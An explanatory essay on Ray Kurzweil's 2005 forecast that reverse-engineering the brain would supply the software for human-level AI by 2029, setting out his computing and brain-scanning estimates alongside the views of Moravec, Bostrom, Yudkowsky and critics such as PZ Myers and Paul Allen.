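# Reverse-engineering the brain as a forecast route to human-level AI: Kurzweil's 2005 prediction and what happened

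## What did futurists of the 2000s mean by reverse-engineering the brain?

To reverse-engineer a device is to study a finished example to learn how it works, usually in order to build something similar. MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* defines reverse-engineering the brain as working backwards from measurements of the living brain to models of how it works. In the 2000s, several well-known futurists expected this work to produce human-level AI, a machine that matches people across the range of human abilities.

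The best known of these futurists was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had developed reading machines for blind people and speech-recognition software, and had published forecasts since the late 1980s. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that decoding the brain's "principles of operation" would supply the software for human-level AI by 2029. In his 2024 sequel, he kept the date but attributed the progress to neural networks trained on data, especially language models. His 2005 forecast therefore included both a date and a route, and either could be wrong even if the other was right.

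### Neurons, neural networks and language models

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends out brief electrical pulses. It meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where a pulse releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 synapses each. That implies about 500 trillion synapses, five times Kurzweil's figure of 100 trillion connections, so these estimates were rough. Much of what a brain learns seems to be stored in the strengths of its synapses.

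An artificial neural network is a program loosely based on this picture. It is made of simple units, each of which takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the total. The strengths start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, the program processes an example with a known answer and measures its error. A procedure called backpropagation then works back from the output through the layers of units to calculate how a small change in the strength of each connection would affect the error, and the program adjusts every strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough examples, the network usually handles new cases well too, although nobody has written down the rules it follows.

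A language model is a very large neural network that has learned in this way to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it predicts the next word or part of a word, and the right answer is whatever comes next in the passage. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models.

In the late 1990s, training neural networks with backpropagation looked like an unpromising way to reach human-level AI. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand units but scaled badly. He also doubted that the real world could provide the detailed error signal it needs, except in specialised tasks. Both doubts were reasonable then, though language models have since overcome them, with billions of connections and an error signal from every word of ordinary text. Someone who shared those doubts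 at the time had good reason to study how the brain learns, since its method plainly worked at full scale.

### Copying a brain, learning from it, or doing without it

People who talked about "the brain route" often confused two different projects, and there was a third option that hardly needed the brain. Hearing is a convenient example because people had tried, or at least planned, all three.

Whole brain emulation, popularly known as uploading, copies one particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. To copy a woman's hearing, technicians would preserve her brain, slice it and image the slices finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly settled on a resolution of 5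 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then trace the cells, identify the synapses and estimate their properties. A simulator would apply local rules, such as how a neuron of a given type responds to a given input, while a simulated ear supplied sound. If everything worked, the copy would recognise voices the woman knew, such as her mother's.

Emulating a person's brain would not require knowing why her auditory circuits are arranged as they are. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it entirely possible to know every component and interaction in a brain without seeing how they produce intelligence. But they thought emulation would still require some understanding, because researchers must know which details to record and how to test the result. Emulation would also be infeasible without what they call scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail, perhaps that of the synapse, below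 which a simpler model can replace the finer workings without changing how the whole brain behaves.

In the sense that matters for Kurzweil's forecast, reverse-engineering the brain means working out its general methods rather than reproducing a particular person's mind. For the auditory system, researchers measure what each stage does to a sound, work out the transformation and write a program that performs it. The program need not contain a counterpart for each neuron. Software that does what a brain region does without copying its wiring is a functional simulation. A functional simulation of the auditory system might hear much as people in general do, but it would not contain any individual's memories of particular voices. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) described a simulation of twelve auditory regions that gave results similar to those of human listeners on tests of sound perception. He added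 that his own team had built findings about early auditory processing into its speech-recognition program and got "a big leap in performance". He gave no figures, so this evidence is relevant but anecdotal.

Engineers can also build a speech recogniser without copying the ear. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992. Thousands of volunteers had recorded hundreds of hours of speech. An automatic learning process turned the recordings into Markov tables, which list how likely one state is to follow another. The finished system could recognise a vocabulary of several thousand words from arbitrary English speakers. Its word detectors came from the recordings, so building them required no measurements of neurons.

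In practice the approaches mix. Kurzweil's recogniser was an existing engineered system that took some of its processing from neuroscience, and in the same talk he said that reverse-engineering would "expand the AI tool kit". Someone who expected AI to come mainly from statistics or logic could accept that modest claim. The forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* depends on a much stronger one, that brain science will supply working models of human intelligence as a whole. The book treats uploading separately, as a further goal.

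### Who expected what

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, is hard to classify because he used the brain mainly to estimate how much computing power would be needed. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion. His estimate in *Mind Children* (1988) was a tenth of that. Moravec explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he scaled up by the number of neurons in the earlier estimate and by volume in the later one. In both versions, he predicted that hardware this powerful would be affordable around the 2020s.

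This kind of yardstick can be used to estimate how large a computer is needed, but not what software it should run. On software, Moravec expected robots to develop from the bottom up, in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. Yet in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, he replied to Anders Sandberg that more specialised methods of control and learning seemed much better for robots than neural networks. He argued that the brain is stuck with very slow components, and robots are not. In the same commentary, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) doubted the yardstick itself, because Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided as limited by processing power. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by the knowledge in their programs, where faster chips might not help.

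Bostrom's 1998 paper argues more directly for reverse-engineering the brain, by which he meant learning enough about its basic principles to use them in a computer "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". This required finding the brain's learning rules, of which he thought there might be only two or three, and the initial structure of an infant's brain, which he had evidence might be fairly simple. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one patch of cortex can take over another's work, the two probably don't depend on separate, elaborate inborn designs. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that the necessary neuroscience might be ready by about 2012.

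Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, made a similar argument in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. He argued that the whole neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, runs one procedure, which stores patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. He thought machines built on that principle could be intelligent without having human emotions or resembling people in other ways.

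Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap was about brain emulation, which they treated as separate from AI. They noted that if researchers reached a high-level understanding of the brain, others could probably use that understanding to build AI directly, which would remove some of the reasons for emulating anyone.

The idea received its most official backing on 15 February 2008, when the US National Academy of Engineering put "Reverse-engineer the brain" on a list of 14 grand challenges, alongside affordable solar energy and clean water. Modha (2008), in *Reverse-engineer the brain*, reposted the academy's full description. In it, the academy attributes part of AI's slow progress to neglect of real brains, comparing early AI researchers to aeronautical engineers who worked on flight "without much learning from birds". Much of the rest concerns medical uses, such as implants for memory loss, artificial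 retinas and better ways to test drugs. An engineer could support the challenge for those reasons alone, without having a view about human-level AI. Kurzweil also sat on the committee that drew up the list, and the National Academy of Engineering's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008) states that the committee did not endorse particular approaches. The list is therefore weak evidence that engineers at large shared his forecast.

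Others expected AI to come by different means. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field and Moravec's adviser, thought in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough and that the missing ingredient was theory. He joked that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Developers on the Cyc project spent years entering facts and rules of thumb by hand. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was building a system called Novamente out of logical inference, evolutionary search and other techniques. He thought that a good enough theory of how a mind is organised would let researchers build one on ordinary computers, without waiting for neuroscience to explain the human mind.

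Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risks of advanced AI, thought the appeal to the brain was bad reasoning. In *Artificial Addition* (2007), he imagined a world that cannot build a pocket calculator. Its experts propose waiting for computers as powerful as a brain, scanning every neuron of a person who can add, or training a neural network, but none of them asks what addition is. *Failure by Analogy* (2008) uses the academy's comparison with flight to draw the opposite lesson. Yudkowsky wrote that the Wright brothers looked at birds, but that birds did not appear in the calculations that showed their aircraft would fly. He said that a network trained by backpropagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He wanted designers to be able to explain what intelligence is and why their machine should have it.

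This argument is strong against anyone who infers that a program will think because it looks a bit like a brain. It is much weaker against emulation because, as one reader of the post pointed out, a sufficiently exact simulation of a bird will fly in a simulated sky. Reverse-engineering falls somewhere in between. Its promise depends on whether researchers have found the principles that produce intelligence or only features that happen to accompany them. The argument shows that likeness to the brain is a poor reason to expect a network to succeed, not that the network will fail.

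It is hard to say exactly how widely people expected reverse-engineering the brain to lead to human-level AI, because the evidence here is a handful of futurists' books and papers, not a poll of AI researchers. The idea was familiar among people who wrote about the long-range future of AI, and respectable enough for a national academy to take seriously. But the academy attributed its diagnosis of AI's troubles only to "some experts", and Bostrom presented brain principles as one of several approaches to the software. Kurzweil said that Tomaso Poggio, a leading vision researcher at MIT, had until recently doubted that AI could learn anything from the brain. Some of those who did want to reverse-engineer the brain were in no particular hurry. *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), a blog post written three days after the academy's announcement, judged success highly likely within the century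 and remarked that 92 years seemed more than enough.

The brain may also have been more prominent in forecasts that gave a date than in AI laboratories. Forecasters who wanted to put a year on human-level AI needed something to measure, such as the number of neurons and synapses in a brain or the resolution of scanners. They could not measure progress towards the conceptual breakthroughs that McCarthy thought AI still needed. Sandberg and Bostrom saw a similar advantage in emulation, which they said had a well-defined goal, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far off success was.

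## How did The Singularity Is Near get from brain scans to human-level AI by 2029?

Kurzweil could put two things on a graph, the price of computing and the resolution of brain scanners, and he built his forecast on both. The argument runs through several chapters of *The Singularity Is Near* and comes down to five steps:

1. Computing power becomes cheap enough. By around 2020, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), enough to do what a human brain does.
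2. Brain scanners become good enough. Their resolution doubles every year, and in the 2020s robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, scan the brain from inside.
3. Researchers turn the scans into working models of the brain's regions soon after the data arrive.
4. Engineers combine the principles behind those models with methods from the rest of AI research.
5. By 2029, a machine passes the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which.

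### How much computing does a brain do?

To reach the figure of 10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion, Kurzweil looked for brain regions whose work a program could already do. He then scaled up the computing power the program needed from that region in proportion to the whole brain.

For the retina, he used Moravec's calculation, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. For hearing, he used software by Lloyd Watts, who modelled the auditory system. Watts estimated that a program needs 10¹¹ cps to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by 1,000 gives 10¹⁴ again. The last estimate came from a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement. The simulation had 10,000 neurons and needed 10⁸ cps, or 10,000 for each neuron. At that rate, a brain of 100 billion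 neurons would need 10¹⁵ cps.

Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as a sign that the method worked. He then rounded up to 10¹⁶ because reverse-engineering was still at an early stage.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three estimates come from parts of the brain that deal with sensing or movement. If the areas that handle planning or language do more computing per neuron, none of the estimates would reflect it. The Texas simulation also modelled individual neurons, so it was not really a functional simulation.

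But a mistake about how much computing the brain needs would not have changed the forecast much. Kurzweil expected price-performance, the computing that a fixed sum buys, to double every year and eventually faster, so he estimated that a thousandfold increase would take only about eight years. If the brain needed a thousand times as much computing as he thought, affordable hardware would arrive in about 2028 instead of 2020, still just before his 2029 date for human-level AI.

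Uploading needs more computing, because the copy has to behave like one particular person. Kurzweil thought this might require simulating individual neurons and even parts of neurons. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, sets out the sum:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² signals a second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹ cps

In the epilogue, Kurzweil gives the capacity of a brain as 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second (cps). The range mostly reflects two different goals rather than a margin of error. The lower figure is for software that does what brains do, and the higher one is for copying a particular person.

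He made a similar pair of estimates for memory. An expert in a field, such as a chess master, knows about 100,000 patterns or facts. If that is 1 percent of what the person knows, the total is ten million. At a million bits each, a brain's working knowledge comes to 10¹³ bits. Recording the state of every connection would take 10¹⁸ bits.

### When would $1,000 buy that much?

A personal computer in 2005 could perform a little over 10⁹ calculations per second (cps). From a chart of past prices, Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2025. He moved this date up to about 2020 for two reasons. First, chips designed for one repetitive job can be a thousand times as cost-effective as general-purpose ones, and simulating a brain would involve many such jobs. Second, at least 99 percent of the computing power connected to the internet was idle, and brain simulations might use it. The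 appendix gives a third date, 2023, based on a formula he fitted to twentieth-century computers. All three dates fall before 2029, so the forecast did not depend on which was right.

Kurzweil is less consistent about how much computing power $1,000 will buy in the early 2030s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives 10¹⁷ cps, a figure from chapter 3 of the book, but chapter 4 gives 10¹⁹. Part of the explanation may be that the lower figure is for ordinary processors, since Kurzweil adds in brackets that special chips and borrowed capacity would raise it to about 10²⁰. But the higher figure fits better with what he wrote elsewhere. Earlier in chapter 3, he predicts that by 2030 $1,000 of computing will match about a thousand brains, which is 10¹⁹ cps. Ten yearly doublings from 10¹⁶ in 2020 give the same result,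 and the formula in the appendix reaches 10¹⁹ in about 2031. In *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil (2007) again expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ cps in 2029.

The discrepancy doesn't matter for human-level AI, because both figures exceed the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil thought it needed, but 10¹⁷ would be a hundred times too low for uploading.

### How would researchers see inside the brain?

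Kurzweil argued that fast hardware would not be intelligent without the right software, and he expected to find that software by looking inside the brain. He compared the brain scanning of his day to studying an unfamiliar computer by placing magnetic sensors around it. The sensors might show that one circuit board is busy whenever the computer updates a database, but not what the board is doing. Engineers who want to understand a competitor's computer attach probes to specific points in the circuits and follow the signals. Kurzweil wanted neuroscientists to be able to do the same with neurons.

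In 2005, neither functional MRI nor magnetoencephalography could show individual neurons. Functional MRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood, could make out details of one to three millimetres and usually took a second or more. Magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, could track changes over thousandths of a second, but only to within about a centimetre. A scanner at Texas A&M University could image a whole mouse brain at 250 nanometres in a month, but it had to slice the brain up.

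Kurzweil argued that the resolution of non-invasive brain scanners was doubling about every twelve months. He measured resolution by volume. Halving the volume of the smallest visible cube shortens its sides by only about a fifth, so it takes three years for a scanner to show details half as wide. If the trend had held for twenty years, scanners would have improved from one millimetre to about a hundredth of a millimetre by the mid-2020s. That is roughly the width of a neuron's cell body and far too coarse to show synapses, so scanners outside the skull still could not have shown how neurons connect.

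Kurzweil therefore relied mainly on nanobots. Billions of them, each seven or eight thousandths of a millimetre across, would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the neurons around them and send the data out wirelessly. The main obstacle he discussed was the blood-brain barrier, a tightly packed layer of cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. A robot small enough to slip through would be too small to do much. But almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so a nanobot could stay in the blood and either push a very thin arm through the barrier or scan the nearby tissue. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, suggested that a nanobot could instead break through the barrier and repair the hole behind it.

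Kurzweil called the 2020s a conservative date for scanning the brain with nanobots. "Conservative" is hard to justify from his evidence, which was that electronic and mechanical parts were getting smaller, that laboratories could already image connections at close range, and that four major conferences were discussing devices for the bloodstream. He had a century of prices to extrapolate from for computing, but no such record for nanobots, because nobody had yet scanned a brain from inside a capillary.

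### Why a partial scan would be enough

Kurzweil wrote that researchers could reverse-engineer a brain region from incomplete scans, as long as they could see enough of its connections to understand the basic pattern. A region may contain billions of neurons but only a limited number of types, and the same arrangement often repeats. The cerebellum, for example, has more than half of the brain's neurons, and its basic wiring pattern recurs billions of times.

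Kurzweil supported this with an argument from genetics. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word. Only about half of that describes the brain. This is far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so the genome must contain fairly compact rules for growing them.

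The argument gives a reason to think that the brain's initial design is simple enough to understand, but a newborn's brain cannot do much. Kurzweil estimated that experience multiplies the information in the brain by about a billion, and he accepted that a machine with the same initial design would also have to learn. In one of the book's dialogues, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky says that educating the machines will be an important part of the process, though people could automate much of it. Once one machine had learned something, the others could copy it. Kurzweil's company had spent years training a computer to recognise speech, and its customers could then download the result in seconds.

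### From scans to working models

Kurzweil thought that modellers were keeping up with the data, and the Texas cerebellum simulation was one of his best examples. Michael Mauk, Javier Medina and their colleagues connected more than 10,000 simulated neurons through 300,000 synapses, using rules like those that guide growth in a real cerebellum. They then gave the simulation a standard learning task. A person who repeatedly hears a tone together with a puff of air to the eye starts to blink at the tone alone, and stops after hearing the tone many times without the puff. After the team adjusted various settings, the simulation learned and unlearned in much the same way. Removing parts of it had effects similar to those of cerebellar damage in rabbits.

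Watts's hearing software, by contrast, was a true functional simulation. It processed sound through five parallel pathways and could pick out one speaker from background noise, which speech-recognition systems had not been able to do before.

In the introduction to his argument, Kurzweil counted impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. The modelled regions tended to be easier to study. The cerebellum, for example, has unusually uniform wiring, and the early stages of hearing start from a signal that anyone can measure. For vision, researchers had preliminary models of two areas and had 36 more to work out. They understood the cerebral cortex, which handles planning and most conscious thought, least of all. Kurzweil's examples show that good data can quickly produce a good model in favourable cases, but it was much less certain that the same would happen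 in the cortex.

Kurzweil argued that models often become simpler at higher levels. A single pancreatic cell is enormously complicated, but a device can do the pancreas's job of regulating insulin without imitating each cell. He expected brain regions to be similar. The comparison is helpful where researchers already know what a region is for, as they do with the pancreas, but for much of the cortex they were still trying to find that out.

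AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argued for rapid growth in understanding without measuring it in years or comparing it with the growth in hardware, so it is also unclear whether the software would be ready in time. He did have figures for scanner resolution and for databases of brain research, which were doubling about once a year. But doubling the data does not necessarily double the understanding, and nobody knew how much understanding was enough. A thousandfold error about hardware would delay the predicted date by eight years, but the delay from an error about software can't be calculated in the same way.

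Kurzweil often met colleagues who expected a detailed understanding of the brain to take a century or more, and he argued that they were wrongly assuming a constant rate of progress. He compared them to biochemists in 1990 who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and could not believe that the job would be finished in fifteen years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so a century's work at the current rate would take only twenty-five years. That would move his colleagues' estimate to about 2030. But unlike genome researchers, who always knew how many letters they had left to read, neuroscientists had no measure of how much work remained.

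### What would the machine be able to do?

Kurzweil expected that by the 2020s engineers would combine principles learned from the brain with existing AI methods, such as neural networks, logical search and programs that evolve by trial and error. The resulting hybrids would recognise patterns as people do and have a computer's speed, exact memory and ability to share what it learns.

Kurzweil set a high standard for success. He defined "human levels" of capability to cover all the ways in which people are intelligent, including musical and artistic talent, creativity, moving through the physical world, and understanding emotions and responding to them well. He considered emotional intelligence the most complex thing the brain does.

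This standard is broader than the Turing test, which Kurzweil also used to mark the arrival of human-level AI and had bet on. Judges who converse by text can ask about music or grief, but they can't check physical skills such as carrying a tray across a crowded room. A program could therefore pass the test in 2029 and still fall short of Kurzweil's definition.

The book forecasts dates for most of the stages. The forecasts up to the Turing test are in chapter 1, and those about uploading are in chapter 4.

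| Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|
| By 2010 | Supercomputers powerful enough to emulate human intelligence |
| By 2020 | The same power in a device the size of a personal computer |
| By about 2025 | A detailed understanding of how every region of the brain works |
| Mid-2020s | "Effective software models of human intelligence" |
| By the end of the 2020s | A machine passes the Turing test |
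| Early 2030s | The computing, memory and scanning needed for uploading |
| End of the 2030s | Successful uploading |

This timetable left little time between scanning the brain and understanding it. Kurzweil expected nanobots to start scanning brains sometime in the 2020s, yet he wanted a detailed understanding of every region by about 2025. Either the nanobots had to arrive very early in the decade and the modellers had to work very quickly, or less powerful scanners had to be good enough. In an interview with Computerworld, he allowed a little more time, giving the late 2020s as a conservative date for an accurate simulation of every region.

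Kurzweil put uploading last, about a decade after the Turing test, so his forecast for 2029 did not cover brain emulation. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he thought that technicians would first have to know which details of a brain mattered. He believed they could confirm this only by first building a functional simulation that passed the Turing test. The absence of uploaded people in 2029 would therefore not count against his date or his route.

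### Where did 2029 come from?

The 2029 date is older than the argument in the 2005 book. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989), Kurzweil expected machines to overtake human intelligence sometime in the first half of the twenty-first century. The publisher's note to his 2024 book traces the 2029 prediction to both *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near*. When O'Keefe asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013) how long it would take to build a working artificial brain, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029".

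In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil recalled that critics of his 1999 book had mainly doubted that computers would become powerful enough. By 2002, he thought that far fewer people doubted this and that the remaining dispute was about software. He responded by pointing to the effort to reverse-engineer the brain, which he compared to the Human Genome Project.

This suggests that the date came mainly from the trend in hardware, and that Kurzweil used reverse-engineering the brain to explain how the software could be ready by then. The closest thing to a calculation in the 2005 book supports this reading. He expected affordable hardware by around 2020 and wrote that the software would take "about a decade longer", without showing how he got that figure. It is reasonable to collect new evidence for an old estimate, but if the date never depended on the scanning data,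 poor progress in scanning would be a weaker reason to abandon it.

### How much depended on the brain?

Kurzweil's claim about the route has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, engineers will get the software for human-level AI by reverse-engineering the brain, and without doing so they will not have it by 2029. On the weak reading, the brain is the best of several sources of ideas, and other methods might produce much of the software.

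A good deal of evidence supports the strong reading. In his fourth chapter, "Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence: How to Reverse Engineer the Human Brain", Kurzweil wrote that understanding the software of intelligence was even more critical than having the hardware, and was the goal of reverse-engineering the brain. He thought that most AI researchers had used other methods only because they lacked the tools to study the brain in detail. In "Long Live AI" (2005), a short version of the argument for Forbes, he wrote that "we need to reverse-engineer the human brain" to understand the principles of human intelligence.

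Other passages in the same chapter fit the weak reading. Kurzweil calls the brain "the most compelling scenario" for mastering the software of intelligence, which implies that there are others, and he expects the final systems to be hybrids. Two years later, he said that progress would come from general AI and reverse-engineering "working together".

If engineers built human-level AI by 2029 with little help from brain scans, the strong reading would be false. The weak reading might still be defensible, but mainly because it is so hard to test. Kurzweil never said how much of a hybrid had to come from the brain.

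The strong reading seems closer to what Kurzweil meant in 2005. It allows for hybrids, because a system can need both the brain's principles and other methods. The timetable is harder to reconcile with the weak reading. If the brain were only one useful source among several, researchers would not need to understand every region of it a few years before a machine passed the Turing test.

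## Would better scans have led to understanding?

Kurzweil's timetable holds only if working models follow soon after the data, and he expected them to. Once researchers had data from brain regions, he said in an interview published in Computerwoche, "we can rather rapidly create detailed mathematical models of them". He based this on an existing model of hearing, a claim that brain regions are simpler to describe than neurons, and an argument from the size of the human genome.

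### The model of hearing

Lloyd Watts's hearing software was Kurzweil's best example. Its first stage imitates the cochlea, the organ of the inner ear that separates a sound into frequencies. The software reproduces quirks of human hearing, such as the way one sound can mask another. The next stage imitates the cochlear nucleus, where different types of cell detect different features of a sound, such as a sudden onset. Later stages help locate the source of a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear and how loud it is there. Watts wanted the program to run in real time so that it would have to cope with messy, real-world sound. He could check its results against biological measurements and listening tests.

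This success shows that the step from data to model can work, but Watts started with unusual advantages. He knew the system's inputs and purpose. Neurobiologists had already worked out which cells in the cochlear nucleus respond to which features, and the Yale neuroscientist Gordon Shepherd called it "one of the best understood regions of the brain". Watts was largely turning existing understanding into a program. He recommended starting at the sensors, where the biology is clearest, and working inwards, and he warned against "blind copying of structures whose purpose we don't understand".

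Working inwards gets harder at every stage because each stage takes its input from the one before. For a region involved in planning, nobody knew what the incoming signals meant or what a correct output would look like, so there was no equivalent of a listening test.

Another of Kurzweil's examples shows that a model can work without explaining much. Ted Berger's group at the University of Southern California studied slices of rat hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories. They stimulated the slices millions of times, recorded which output followed each input, and put a mathematical model of the relationship on a chip. They planned to disable the hippocampus in live animals and see whether the chip restored memory. Such a chip could be valuable as a replacement part for a damaged brain, but it would be less useful for building a mind from nothing, because it converts one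 pattern of pulses into another without revealing what either pattern stands for.

### Are brain regions simpler than their neurons?

Kurzweil used computers as well as the pancreas to illustrate his claim that models get simpler at higher levels. A single transistor, one of the tiny switches in a chip, needs complicated equations to describe it, but a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers needs only a few formulas. A handful of pages can describe a whole computer by listing its instructions and registers, which hold the numbers it is working on.

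That is true of computers partly because engineers designed them so that programmers could ignore the transistors. Brains evolved, so there was no such reason for their levels to be separate. Anthony Bell, a neuroscientist at the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, pointed out that molecular processes inside cells constantly change how neurons respond. He concluded that an honest researcher "would have to reject the neuron level as a separate computing level". Thomas Ray made a related objection about blood. It keeps the brain alive but also delivers hormones that carry information, so a modeller can't simply leave it out as life support.

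Kurzweil answered both critics in the book's ninth chapter, much of which Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints. He replied to Ray that hormones carry very little information and affect a great many synapses at once, so a model can treat them as changes to a few settings. That seems right. He replied to Bell that simulations of brain regions already used realistic neurons, and that much of the brain's complication was "more apparent than real". Watts's software is decent evidence of this for hearing, since it leaves out individual neurons and still behaves much like human hearing. There was no comparable model to test the claim for most of the cortex.

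Even where a simple description of a region exists, researchers still have to find it. Kurzweil's genome argument runs into the same difficulty.

### What the size of the genome implies

Ray had also suggested that matching a brain might take "billions of lines of code", and Kurzweil used the genome to argue that this was far too many. In his 2005 book, he estimated that the genome could be compressed to 30 to 100 million bytes.

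He gave other figures elsewhere, including 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and 50 million in 2010, but all of them are far too small to hold a plain list of the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where 100 trillion connections lead would take more than 400 trillion bytes, millions of times as much as any of Kurzweil's figures.

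In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil compared the genome's rules for growing a brain to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, an image that shows new detail however far one zooms in. The formula, Z = Z² + C, has only six characters. For each point C, a computer starts with Z at zero and repeatedly squares Z and adds C. The point belongs to the set if Z does not grow without limit. Kurzweil thought a few tens of thousands of bytes could likewise specify the cerebellum's repeated wiring, including some random variation in each copy.

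The biologist PZ Myers attacked the argument in an August 2010 post that Gizmodo republished, calling the idea that the genome encodes the brain's design "utterly false". The genome holds molecular tools and rules for when cells use them. The brain takes shape as cells interact, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

Kurzweil replied in an open letter that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome, and had used the genome only to show that the brain's design was of a manageable size. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men thought researchers would have to examine the brain itself. They still disagreed about whether the genome's size reveals anything about the brain's complexity.

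In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) compared the genome to an Intel processor. Counting the processor's transistors does not reveal how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect software copy of the processor does not include the game *Halo: Reach*. Myers also doubted that the cortex was as repetitive as Kurzweil claimed. The pyramidal neurons common there share a general form, but each is "as unique as a snowflake", and he argued that a brain made of identical copies would not work.

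Myers is right that the genome puts no limit on the complexity of an adult brain, but Kurzweil had already allowed for this in his estimate of how much experience adds. Kurzweil has the better case on the brain's initial design. Any differences between two pyramidal neurons that the genome does not specify must come from chance or from the cells' surroundings, including what the brain experiences. A program can generate random variation with little computation, and Kurzweil always expected the machine to learn.

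But a short design can be very hard to find. In 2010 Kurzweil put the brain's share of the genome at 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits. There are 2^200,000,000 possible strings of that length, and knowing the length does not help anyone pick the right one. Cells also rely on existing chemistry to read the genome, and a programmer would have to simulate that chemistry or find a way around it.

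Kurzweil's own comparison of the brain to the Mandelbrot set shows the problem with relying on better scans. A brain scan is like the picture of the set, and Kurzweil needed the formula that produces it. Anyone who has the formula can draw the picture, but recovering the formula from the picture is much harder. Zooming in only gives more of the same kind of detail. It would help far more to suspect that the picture came from repeating a simple calculation.

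Myers's second complaint, which does not depend on the genome, was that Kurzweil had given no starting value for his exponential growth in understanding and no way to measure how much was known or how much remained. Myers remarked that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but won't be a million dollars in twenty years. At 5 percent interest, it would be less than three cents. This objection holds, since Kurzweil gave figures only for data, not for understanding.

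### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that understanding the brain gets harder as research advances. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways they thought the software for human-level AI could be produced: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045, when Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to transform human life.

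They called the obstacle to understanding a "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they contrast the brain with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Evolution and the environment, they say, have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, so the closer researchers look, the more variation they find. If that is right, better scanners could make the job look bigger, because each doubling of the data would add to what researchers had to explain.

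Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes a similar worry raised by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He estimated that working out the interactions among the two million neurons of a visual cortex would take about ten million years, even if computers kept improving at the pace of Moore's law. His proposed solution was modularity. If the parts of a system form groups, as in electronic circuits, researchers can study each group and then the links between groups, instead of checking every combination of parts. Kurzweil's case for brain regions also depends on the brain being modular in this way.

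Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had not engaged with its arguments. The most relevant here is the genome argument, that fewer than 100 million bytes of genetic information can't specify every circuit separately, so evolution can't have designed each one individually. But Allen and Greaves also mentioned the environment, which the genome argument doesn't address, since years of experience could shape a vast number of circuits in different ways. The brake is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the detailed wiring of an adult brain, but less of one for someone who only wants the rules by which the brain develops and learns.

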